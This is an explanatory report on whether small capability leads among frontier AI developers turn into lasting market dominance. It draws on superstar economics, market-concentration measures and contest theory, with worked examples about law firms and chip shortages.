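# Do small capability leads in frontier AI become lasting winner-take-all concentration?

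## What would it mean for a small AI lead to last?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Only a few companies build them, and at most moments one company has a small capability edge, meaning its model does some kinds of work slightly better than the next best. The gap in sales can be much larger. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in about $17 billion, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took in about $10 billion, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). If a slightly better model brings in far more money, and that money pays for the next slightly better model, one company could stay ahead for a long time. If rivals catch up within months, the same company could end up with ordinary profits after spending heavily on computer chips.

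### How AI companies earn money

Individuals mostly pay by subscription, such as Claude Pro, which costs $20 a month according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Businesses more often pay by use, through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. The developer bills by the number of tokens, which are short pieces of text. Some large customers also sign fixed-rate contracts for reserved capacity. Enterprise customers bring in roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

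API customers pay mostly for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers or do work. In the first half of 2026, a million tokens of output cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo's *Three theses on AI value capture*.

Metered use has grown rapidly because software agents now account for most of it. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, and it may call the model dozens of times before it finishes. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly use on its marketplace, through which programs reach many companies' models, rose from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Agents' share of those tokens rose from 19% to 79%. A company's AI bill now depends less on how many employees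 have accounts and more on how much work it gives to AI.

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, distinguish a large fixed cost of training a model, a smaller fixed cost of adapting it to each area of use, and a low cost for each answer. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that the cost of a frontier training run has grown roughly 2.4-fold each year since 2016. Fixed costs favour whoever sells the most. A developer that spends $1 billion on training has to recover $1,000 from each of a million customers, but only $100 from each of ten million. High fixed costs also reduce the number of potential competitors before anyone sells anything. Zava (2026), in *Kingmaking*, calculates that doubling the cost of a first training run removes about two thirds of the investors who could pay for it.

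Each answer costs little compared with training, but it still occupies specialised chips for a while, so AI developers do not have the near-zero cost of an extra copy that made ordinary software so profitable. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). (An S-1 is the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States.) The chips are also scarce. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection that AI chips would take 60% of the output of N3, an advanced manufacturing process at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, in 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Developers therefore reserve capacity long in advance. Anthropic's contracts come to $630 billion, and it cannot cancel 70% of that, so it will owe that share even if customers leave.

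### Who competes at the end of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead the market. Pejic thinks Meta's Llama and SpaceX's Grok matter little in it, and expects a race between Anthropic and Google alone because OpenAI's losses make it harder to raise the capital it needs. That is one columnist's forecast, and OpenAI still sells far more to businesses through its API than Google does.

The developers of open-weight models trail these companies. They publish their models' trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it. The best open-weight models are some months behind the American leaders, and most are Chinese: Kimi from Moonshot, DeepSeek, GLM from Zhipu and Qwen from Alibaba.

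These models' market share depends on whether it is measured in tokens or spending. In September 2026, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed nearly 400 American business decision-makers. According to 岳's (2026) account of the survey in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, open models handled 19% of the tokens that US enterprises used but earned only 4% of what those enterprises spent on models. 吕 (2026) reported in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* that by 1 November, Chinese models had drawn more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter for 27 weeks in a row. OpenRouter's customers are probably more price-sensitive than most, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to shop around.

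### Two views of where this goes

Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe the main bet of the leading laboratories and their investors as the view that whoever has the most capable model captures the value AI creates. Pejic supports this view by arguing that cash often buys model quality, so access to capital protects the leader.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo themselves hold the opposing view, that models are close to interchangeable and competition will erase their makers' margins. A customer can change provider by editing a configuration setting, and cheap open models limit how far anyone can raise prices. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) likewise expect each new frontier model to become a commodity within months.

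Both views could be right about different markets. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, argues that the disagreement comes down to how interchangeable models become and how much a competitive one costs to build. If models are interchangeable and cheap to build, they end up like generic drugs. If they are interchangeable but expensive to build, a few giant firms sell them the way oil companies sell crude. If they are distinct and cheap to build, there are many specialised leaders. Gahntz thinks the frontier laboratories' valuations are justified only if models stay distinct and expensive to build.

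AI models can be more or less interchangeable. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, a 2026 paper that models how developers compete for rankings, concludes that developers can converge in overall performance while each keeps its own strengths. Two models with the same average score may therefore perform very differently on the task a particular buyer cares about.

### Four links between a small edge and dominance

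A small edge turns into lasting dominance only through several steps:

1. An edge wins spending.
2. Spending becomes profit.
3. Profit or use produces the next edge.
4. Market position becomes power over others.

There is decent evidence that customers follow the better model. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 but grew only 45% in the third, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes much of the slowdown to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals'. Mowshowitz also mentions a possible seasonal dip, and *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation, so the slowdown is not conclusive evidence. A better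 model may not win over buyers who are held back by something other than capability. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that wants AI to flag fraud. Existing models can already do much of the analysis, but officials still have to justify every adverse decision legally and defend it on appeal.

Spending does not automatically lead to profit either. Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter but ran an operating loss that Pejic puts at 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies' accounts are not strictly comparable. Price competition can pass most of a model's value to its users, and a developer that earns a margin is under pressure to spend it on the next training run.

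The most contested step is whether a company can turn today's earnings into a future lead. Anthropic's core plan, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, is to use AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. If the plan works, a small lead in models becomes a lead in developing new ones. Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT reach nearly the opposite result with a model of how capability grows with computing power. Their finding, as summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's brief *AI* (2026), is that the return on extra computing shrinks so much over time that even the companies that scale fastest could gain little or no advantage on prominent capability measures. The two positions are compatible if the gains from using AI to build AI come from better methods rather than more chips.

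A leading AI developer could also extend its lead by learning from how people use its models. Google pulled away from Microsoft in search partly because more searches produced better results, which attracted more searches. Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that AI developers can repeat this with business customers, because contracts usually bar developers from training on those customers' data. They think coding may be an exception.

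That a lasting lead would bring power is a different kind of claim, because it concerns people who may never buy anything from the leader. Korinek and Vipra argue that if AI comes to do most cognitive work, concentration in the AI market would probably give the companies in control more power over social and political life than any firm has had before. Their argument depends on AI doing most cognitive work, because dominating a market does not by itself bring such power. A company could sell nearly all the world's zips and control only their price. Power also does not require profit, since a government or a patient investor could keep a loss-making laboratory going if nobody else could match its model.

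If each link had a 70% chance of holding and the links were independent, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance of holding. But the links are not independent, because a very large lead would make all of them more likely to hold. This is partly why people who expect AI to speed up AI research worry much more about concentration than people who don't.

### Three outcomes

A large reward means the leader earns far more than the next-best company for some period, out of proportion to its edge. This requires only the first two links to hold. A lasting reward means the leader keeps earning it after rivals have matched the model that first won the customers. To do that, the company must either renew its edge each time rivals catch up or rely on switching costs, which are what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing supplier. Wider power means the company can impose decisions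 on people who have no practical alternative, including outside the AI market.

The British company EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its chief engineer shared a Nobel prize for the work in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed a rescue. According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, this was because EMI had put all the revenue from the invention back into staying ahead. EMI was also a record company, so the scanner may not explain the whole collapse. The case still fits the worry about AI developers fairly well, since they too must keep paying for the next generation of models in order to sell the current one.

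When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, ChatGPT took 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, took another 30%. Google had 7%. These shares were of a small market, worth about $3 billion in 2023. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had models that scored above the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running them. OpenAI kept part of its commercial advantage after its technical lead faded. It still led in users and revenue in late 2024, and ChatGPT remains the most popular consumer chatbot, though Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI in total revenue.

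### Measuring concentration

A company's market share is its percentage of all sales in a market. Economists often combine the shares into one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), by squaring each share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, estimated that Anthropic had 55% of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. That gives

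55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067.

The remaining 5% of the market adds at most 25 points to the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about two and a half. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, and its API figures leave out much of what Google earns, because Google bundles a lot of its AI into its office and cloud products. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gets a far lower concentration index for frontier models, about 1,150, by measuring usage across a dozen providers instead of business spending through APIs. Both numbers are valid for the markets they describe, but only the one based on spending bears on whether a lead brings a large reward.

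A high index does not prove that a company can overcharge. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that concentration can rise simply because efficient firms win customers. The index also does not show whether a lead lasts. Two markets could both score 4,067 every year, even if the same company always held the 55% share in one and a new company took that share each January in the other.

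Akimitsu also finds much higher scores further up the supply chain than among model developers. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, scores 4,174, and the advanced packaging that joins chips together scores 8,100. The machines that print the most advanced chips score the full 10,000, because one company makes all of them.

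## How can a slightly better model earn far more than the next best?

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why a few comedians, musicians and athletes earn so much more than others who are almost as good. He argued that small differences in quality produce large differences in income when buyers see several mediocre performances as a poor replacement for one good one, and when technology lets one performer reach a very large market. Economists call this the superstar effect. To illustrate the first condition, Rosen suggested that most patients would pay over 10% more for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives than other surgeons.

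### Rosen's price rule

Rosen derived the effect from a cost that buyers bear whatever the quality. Going to a concert takes an evening, and a dull concert takes as much of the evening as a good one. Let q be the quality of a concert, p the ticket price and s the cost of the buyer's time. A buyer who wants the most quality for the money compares (p + s)/q, the full cost per unit of quality. Competition pushes that ratio to the same value, v, for every concert that sells tickets. Rearranging gives the price rule:

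p(q) = vq − s.

If v is $1 and s is $60, a concert of quality 100 sells for $40 and one of quality 97 sells for $37, so 3% more quality brings an 8% higher price.

The better performer also plays to more people. Each performer keeps adding seats until one more seat costs as much as a ticket brings in, so a higher ticket price justifies a bigger hall. If the cost of an extra seat rises in proportion to the size of the audience, the better performer draws 8% more people and earns about 17% more. If that cost rises very slowly, as it does with broadcasting, an 8% higher price might justify an audience twice the size, and the performer with the same 3% edge would then earn about 2.2 times as much.

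If a performer sells m tickets, one more unit of quality adds v × m to income. Better performers sell more tickets, so each further unit of quality adds more income than the last, and income rises faster than quality.

### What television did to entertainers' pay

Rosen's claim about technology is hard to test because new technology usually arrives first where business is already good. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) avoids this problem by studying the arrival of television in the United States, where the government used fixed characteristics such as population to decide the order in which places got stations. Early stations had to film near their antennas, so each new station expanded the market for local performers. Successful entertainers had typically played to a few hundred people at a time, and television gave them audiences roughly ten times larger.

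Koenig compared 722 local labour markets, with and without television stations, across the censuses from 1940 to 1970. A local station raised the share of entertainers whose incomes were in the top 1% nationally from 4% to 8%. The share with incomes between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose about half as much in proportion, and the true effect there could be zero. The number of entertainers on middling pay fell. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13% in areas that could receive a signal, though the fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to over 20%.

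Local booms do not easily explain the pattern. In 1948 regulators found an error in their model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Places that narrowly missed getting a station showed no change in top pay. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, stations could show programmes filmed elsewhere, and by 1970 the local effect had disappeared. Korla Pandit, an organist with a popular Los Angeles show, did not become famous nationally and reportedly went back to teaching piano.

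About 60% of the television stars of 1950 had already been in the top tenth of earners in 1940, so television mostly enlarged the audiences of people who were already successful. The study is good evidence that a bigger market concentrates income at the top, but Koenig had no measure of talent, so it can't show how small the differences in talent were.

### Market share and profit

Rosen's price rule assumes many sellers, each with rivals that are slightly better and slightly worse. Frontier AI has three main sellers, so an example with two models fits it better.

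Suppose one model scores 100 and the other 97, a million buyers each value a point at $100 a year, and the two models cost the same to serve. If buyers agree on quality and care about nothing else, the leader can take every sale by charging just under $300 more than its rival. The rival can respond by cutting its price to cost, which leaves the leader with at most

3 × $100 × 1,000,000 = $300 million a year.

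The leader has the entire market, and an HHI of 10,000, but it earns only $300 million, or 3% of the $10 billion its model is worth to buyers. That wouldn't cover a $1 billion training run each year.

Real buyers have other preferences. Some like the way one model writes, and others have already built their software around its rival. The logit model is a common way to describe this. It sets the ratio of two models' market shares at equal prices to exp(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in quality points and β measures how much a point of quality counts against everything else buyers care about. A three-point gap gives a ratio of 1.35, or about 57 to 43, if β is 0.1, and a ratio of 20, or about 95 to 5, if β is 1.

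The two sellers would not keep their prices equal, because a leader can often earn more by raising its price and losing a few customers. The table shows the results when each seller chooses its most profitable price given the other's. Profit means revenue minus the cost of serving customers, without subtracting training costs.

| Buyers | Leader's share at equal prices | Leader's share after both set prices | Leader's yearly profit | Runner-up's yearly profit |
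|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other preferences dominate (β = 0.1) | 57% | 52% | $1.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Quality dominates (β = 1) | 95% | 71% | $250 million | $40 million |
| Only quality matters | 100% | 100% | $300 million | $0 |

The leader earns most in the row where its share is smallest. Buyers there have strong preferences and will accept high prices, which keeps both sellers' profits high. The leader's edge adds little, since two equal models would earn $1 billion each. When only quality matters, two equal models would earn nothing, so the leader's entire $300 million comes from its edge. A leader can therefore have a high market share but a modest profit, or a large profit that has little to do with being ahead.

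The example leaves out any third option. If a cheap open-weight model would do the job, neither seller could charge enough to make a billion dollars.

Korinek and Ng (2017), in *The Macroeconomics of Superstars*, found a similar ceiling in a model of software. A firm pays a fixed cost to automate part of the work in its industry, and can then repeat that part at no further cost. If this saves only a little, competition from firms using the old method limits the price, and the firm's margin on each sale is just the saving. If the saving is above a threshold, the firm can charge the full monopoly price and still undercut its rivals. In the model, the threshold depends on how sensitive buyers are to price. If a 1% price rise loses 4% of sales, the saving has to exceed 25% of the old cost.

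The firm in Korinek and Ng's economic model must also stop others from copying its innovation. They note that the superstar effect would disappear if all such innovations were free to use. Open-weight models make some AI innovations free to use, after a delay of some months.

### Can several cheap answers replace one good one?

Koenig told the American Economic Association, in *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), that superstar effects don't arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good person. They can arise in comedy because two mediocre comedians don't add up to one good show. In the MIT lecture slides *Superstars and Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) credits the economist Michael Sattinger with the related idea that an employer cannot combine several workers into one "super-worker", so a single person has to do the job of a doctor or a chief executive.

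AI models are easier to combine. Suppose a cheap model solves a coding task 30% of the time, and an automatic test can check each attempt. The chance that at least one of seven independent attempts succeeds is 92%. At prices from the first half of 2026, seven attempts with MiniMax M2.5 would cost about a third as much as one with Claude Opus 4.6, if every attempt were the same length.

Repeated attempts only help if failure is partly a matter of luck and success is easy to recognise. A model that can't do the task at all will fail on the hundredth attempt too, and repeated attempts by the same model often go wrong in the same way. If a lawyer has to read every draft, generating seven drafts instead of one gives the lawyer seven times as many to read.

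The s in Rosen's rule is the cost of the lawyer's time spent checking answers. When software does the checking, s is close to zero, and a model that is 3% better sells for about 3% more. If checking costs $90 and the two models' answers are worth $100 and $97 before that cost, the models sell for $10 and $7, so the better one sells for 43% more. The superstar effect should be strongest in work that people have to check by hand.

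Long tasks also favour the better model. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, compared with about 5% for a model that gets each step right 97% of the time. Agents that detect and fix their own mistakes will narrow that gap, perhaps by a lot.

### How many customers can the leader serve?

Every answer uses chips, so a developer can serve only as many buyers as its computing capacity allows. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $16.28 billion of revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers, according to Kahn (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, serving customers is cheap enough for one company to supply a very large market if it can get the chips. Computing for research and development cost another $9.7 billion.

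In the spring of 2026, Anthropic could not get enough computing capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, and that when Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much capacity, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short.

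A shortage can also keep the best model off the market. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's next flagship, was so expensive to run that the company said it would have to make the model much more efficient before a general release.

In the two-model example, suppose the leader has enough chips to serve only 400,000 of the million buyers. The other 600,000 have to use the 97-point model, so the leader's share can't go above 40%. Because those buyers have no alternative, the runner-up no longer needs to sell at cost, and the leader can charge $300 more than whatever the runner-up charges. A shortage of chips therefore limits the leader's share but may raise both companies' profits, at least until someone with spare capacity enters the market. Some of Anthropic's wide margin over its serving costs may come from scarcity rather than a better model.

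Scarcity also affects who gets the best AI model. Autor's slides describe an economic model by Marko Terviö in which output is a manager's ability multiplied by the size of the firm. The most able managers end up at the largest firms, where a little more ability is worth the most. An AI model that its developer can copy without limit doesn't need to be matched to buyers this way, because every buyer can use it at once. But when capacity is short, the developer has a reason to sell to the buyers who gain most from the extra quality.

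It isn't clear how long the shortage will last. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to serve them. But The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that chip brokers are seeing AI startups quietly try to offload capacity. On 30 November 2026, Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* reported that Anthropic was handing back rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by more than a quarter. If chips become plentiful, the same edge should win the leader more of the market, probably at lower prices.

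### Superstar researchers

The clearest recent use of Rosen's model is about the people who build AI. In *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), Epoch AI notes that the best-paid researchers at frontier laboratories earn over ten times more than most of their colleagues, who earn around a million dollars a year. It argues that pay gaps this large could arise even if the stars were only slightly better than their colleagues, rather than ten times better.

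Both of Rosen's conditions seem to fit. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, and a handful of models serve them all, so one researcher's improvement can reach all of them. Extra researchers are a poor replacement for better ones, because a laboratory has chips for only a limited number of experiments. Epoch AI imagines a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they learn the same two things.

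Epoch AI also compares pay across occupations in US government data. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4. That fits the model, since an actor can reach millions of people and a truck driver can drive only one truck. But it is a much weaker test than Koenig's because the two jobs differ in many other ways. Epoch AI adds that competition between laboratories further raises top researchers' pay.

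Epoch AI acknowledges gaps in its argument. Top researchers know trade secrets, including the results of experiments that would be very expensive for rivals to repeat, and many of them manage teams. Either could raise their pay without any superstar effect. Nobody has a good measure of how much better one researcher is than another, and existing tests cover only small, isolated tasks. The pay estimates are also rough, and those for star researchers come from news reports.

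If Epoch AI is right, pay is a poor measure of ability. A researcher who earns 100 times as much as another might be only twice as good. An AI system that matched the higher-paid researcher would then speed up research much less than the salaries suggest.

The same reasoning applies to how much of its reward a leading developer can keep. When its lead depends on a few people whom rivals can hire away, those people can demand a large share of the resulting earnings.

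## How much will rivals spend on AI to beat one another?

In the superstar model, buyers want a better product for its own sake, as a concert audience does. But some buyers want better AI because they need to beat a rival. A law firm needs a better case than the other side's, so how much it should spend on AI depends on how much its opponent spends.

### Prizes for finishing ahead

In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen asked why a vice-president's salary might triple on promotion to president, even though the person's skills don't triple that day. They explained that the president's salary is a prize, which makes everyone who might win it work harder in the years before. In this kind of contest, called a rank-order tournament, the reward depends on finishing ahead of the others, regardless of the margin.

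In the simplest version, two contestants each produce output equal to their effort plus some luck. Whoever produces more gets a prize W1, and the other gets a smaller prize W2. Each contestant keeps adding effort until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

(W1 − W2) × g(0) = C′(effort).

Here g(0) is how much one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning when the two rivals are level, and C′(effort) is the cost of that unit.

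Suppose two law firms are fighting a case that leaves the winner $10 million better off than the loser, and we can score the quality of their work in points. Luck moves each firm's result up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 points. One more point of quality raises a firm's chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points, which is worth $280,000, so each firm keeps improving its case until the next point would cost that much. If the stakes double, the same point is worth $560,000 and both firms spend more. Halving the standard deviation has the same effect, because each extra point then raises the chance of winning by twice as much.

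Both firms in the lawsuit do the same calculation, so they end up with equally good cases and a 50% chance each, the same odds they would have had if neither had spent anything. When employees compete for a prize, their effort isn't wasted, because the employer wanted the work done anyway. Lazear and Rosen showed that competition between employers for staff keeps the gap between the winner's and loser's prizes at the level where extra effort is worth making, whereas nobody adjusts the stakes of a lawsuit this way.

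*Performance Manipulation* (2026) extends the idea to contests in which people use AI. In its model, wider gaps between prizes make contestants of every ability aim higher, and more capable AI raises average performance.

### Two law firms and $10 million

Lazear and Rosen's condition requires a measure of quality and a distribution of luck. The economist Gordon Tullock devised a simpler contest, in which the odds depend directly on spending. If two firms spend x1 and x2, the first wins with probability

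x1^r / (x1^r + x2^r).

The number r measures how strongly spending decides the result. A firm that spends twice as much as its opponent wins 67% of the time if r is 1 and 74% of the time if r is 1.5. In a lawsuit where the facts decide the outcome whatever the lawyers do, r is close to zero.

Luis Corchón's *The theory of contests* lists litigation among the standard examples of such a contest. Two equal sides competing for a prize worth V each spend r × V/4. If the firms are competing for $10 million and spend only on AI, each spends $2.5 million when r is 1 and $3.75 million when r is 1.5.

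When r is 1, a firm does best by spending $2.5 million if its rival spends that much. Matching the rival gives it a 50% chance of $10 million, which leaves $2.5 million on average after costs. Spending $3.5 million raises the chance to 58% but leaves only $2.33 million. Spending $1.5 million cuts the chance to 37.5% and leaves $2.25 million. If the two firms could agree to spend nothing, each would still have a 50% chance and be left with $5 million on average.

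In this model, each firm still spends $2.5 million when tokens get cheaper. If the price halves, it buys twice as many.

Total spending rises with the number of rivals. When r is 1 and the prize is worth $10 million, two rivals together spend half of its value, three spend two thirds, and ten spend 90%, although each of the ten spends only $900,000.

### A 10% better model

Now suppose one firm has AI that is 10% more effective, so each dollar it spends counts as $1.10. Corchón shows that two firms with the same costs and the same stakes still spend the same amount as each other, and differ only in their odds of winning. The better-equipped firm's chance of winning is 1.1/2.1, or about 52%, when r is 1, and about 54% when r is 1.5.

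The winner still takes the whole $10 million, but the firm with the worse AI wins nearly half the time. When r is 1, a firm would need AI nine times as effective as its opponent's to win 90% of such cases.

A small edge still raises the better-equipped firm's expected profit from $2.5 million to about $2.74 million. A firm that fights hundreds of cases would notice the difference, though a client with one lawsuit probably wouldn't.

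Both firms spend less when one has a larger advantage. If r is 1 and one firm's AI is twice as effective as the other's, each firm spends $2.22 million. If it is four times as effective, each spends $1.6 million. The weaker firm spends less because it will probably lose, and the stronger firm can then spend less too. Economists call this the discouragement effect.

In contests with three or more sides, the weakest might not compete. Under Corchón's condition, if two firms are equally matched and a third gets half as much from each dollar, the third should spend nothing.

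### When spending eats up the whole prize

Lazear and Rosen point out that their tournament works only if luck plays a large enough part. Without luck, each firm would want to spend one dollar more than the other until spending neared $10 million, when one firm would do better to drop out. The other could then win by spending almost nothing, so the first would want to come back in.

This is an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid and the highest bidder wins. Neither firm can settle on a fixed amount, because its rival could then win by spending a dollar more. In equilibrium, each firm is equally likely to spend any amount between zero and $10 million. Each spends $5 million on average, so together they spend an average of $10 million, the full value of the prize. In half of these contests, they spend more than that combined.

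Both firms are acting rationally. A firm that spends $6 million has a 60% chance of winning $10 million, so it breaks even on average, as it would by spending any other amount up to $10 million. The firms' average total spending can't exceed the value of the prize, because a firm that expected to lose money would stay out.

Firms may together spend as much as the prize is worth even when luck still plays some part in who wins. In Tullock's contest, where r measures how strongly spending affects the odds of winning, this happens with two equal rivals when r is 2 and with three when r is 1.5.

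| Contest for $10 million | Each firm's spending with equal AI | Share of the prize used up | Chance of winning with 10% better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tullock, r = 1 | $2.5 million | 50% | 52% |
| Tullock, r = 1.5 | $3.75 million | 75% | 54% |
| All-pay auction | $5 million on average | 100% on average | 55% |

Even in the all-pay auction, a firm with 10% better AI wins only 55% of the time. Luck doesn't affect who wins once both firms have chosen what to spend, but neither knows in advance how much the other will spend.

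### Selling to one side or both

If both law firms can buy the better model, each firm's dollar counts as $1.10 and the odds go back to 50%. Lazear and Rosen similarly point out that luck doesn't change a ranking when it affects both contestants equally.

When r is 1, a firm expects a profit of $2.27 million instead of $2.5 million if only its rival has the better model. Each firm would therefore pay up to about $230,000 for access, on top of its token spending, to avoid falling behind. If both pay the maximum, the seller collects about $465,000 in fees, and neither firm's odds improve.

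Unpredictable Patterns' *The token race* gives a real example of both sides buying AI. UK councils announced that they were adopting it for planning decisions, partly to deal with a growing number of objections residents wrote with AI.

The seller could instead offer the model to only one firm. That firm would win 52% of the time and expect $2.74 million, while the other would expect $2.27 million. Each firm would therefore pay up to the difference, about $475,000, for exclusive access. That is slightly more than the seller gets from selling to both.

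If the model is twice as effective as the alternative, exclusive access matters much more, because the firm that has it wins two thirds of the time. The seller could charge $3.33 million for an exclusive licence, compared with $2.78 million in fees from both firms. But the firms spend less on tokens when the contest is unequal, $4.44 million instead of $5 million. If both firms buy all their tokens from this seller, it collects $7.78 million either way. A seller that is short of chips might prefer the exclusive deal, because it earns the same money from fewer tokens. If the excluded firm buys its tokens from another developer, the seller does better by selling to both.

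Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues (2022), in *Selling Information in Competitive Environments*, studied a related problem in which one seller has information that several competing buyers want, such as data on which product a shopper would like. Rivalry makes it more profitable for the seller to give the right answer to only one buyer. The seller's ability to do this is limited because buyers who expect bad advice will ignore it, and the limit tightens as competition gets fiercer.

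In earlier work, Jehiel and colleagues found that a seller may do best by charging the buyers and then selling to none of them. In the law-firm example with a 10% better model, the seller could collect the same $465,000 for promising to keep the model from both firms, as long as each believed the other would otherwise get it.

Actual deals have been less exclusive. The law firm Freshfields (2026) announced in April that it would get early access to future Anthropic models. About 5,700 people were already using the firm's AI platform, which includes Claude. Goodman, a legal technology columnist, reports that the partnership isn't exclusive and that Freshfields also relies on Google's Gemini. He adds that the tools it builds with Anthropic could eventually go on sale to other law firms. Any edge from early access would last only until Anthropic released the model to everyone or a rival developer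 matched it.

The US government has restricted access more tightly. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to customers the Trump administration had approved. Anthropic restored its Mythos 5 model for a small group of companies that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. The government cited cybersecurity, and OpenAI expected to release its model more widely within weeks. Even so, companies had a commercial reason to want approval. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported strong demand for places in a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies the most advanced models before the public gets them.

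Developers usually get to use their own models first. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, as saying that the Astra model was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. He said it let the company bring some of its plans forward by six months.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) proposes that no developer use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel's main concern is model safety, but the rule would also give rivals access to the model before its developer could use it to build the next one.

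### Is most AI spending a contest?

Much AI spending is not meant to beat rivals. A company that uses AI to translate its manuals gains whether or not its competitors do the same. If most spending is like this, the law-firm example describes only a small part of the market.

Spending trends give some support to this objection. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that companies' AI bills are rising as prices fall. In Tullock's contest, a lower price leaves the bill unchanged. Ordinary demand explains the rise more easily, because companies find many more tasks worth giving to AI at lower prices. But companies in a contest might also raise their AI bills by moving money from lawyers' hours to AI, so the trend isn't conclusive.

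Spending can also be partly productive. Suppose that each dollar a law firm spends on AI for a lawsuit also saves it 60 cents of other work. The net cost of each dollar is then 40 cents, so when r is 1 each firm spends $6.25 million instead of $2.5 million, but its net cost is still $2.5 million. A large AI bill in a competitive industry therefore doesn't mean that most of the money is wasted.

Cheap AI can draw more people into contests. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) mentions a surge in research funding applications that people have linked to heavy AI use, which may bring the cost of effort close to zero. Corchón's survey suggests an opposing force, because people can choose productive work instead. In a $10 million contest with r = 1, ten firms will enter if each could earn $100,000 elsewhere, but only five if each could earn $400,000. If AI makes productive work more rewarding,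 it will draw some people out of contests.

Litigation, competitive bidding and grant applications are clearly contests, at least in part. For most other uses of AI, the value of the work probably explains spending better than rivalry does.

### The laboratories' own race

AI developers are competing for a prize that Epoch AI describes as the automation of much human work, which might be worth tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the prize were worth $10 trillion, raising a lab's chance of winning by one percentage point would be worth $100 billion. Epoch AI suggests that this incentive could push spending beyond what is good for society, as happens when high-frequency traders pay huge sums to trade slightly faster.

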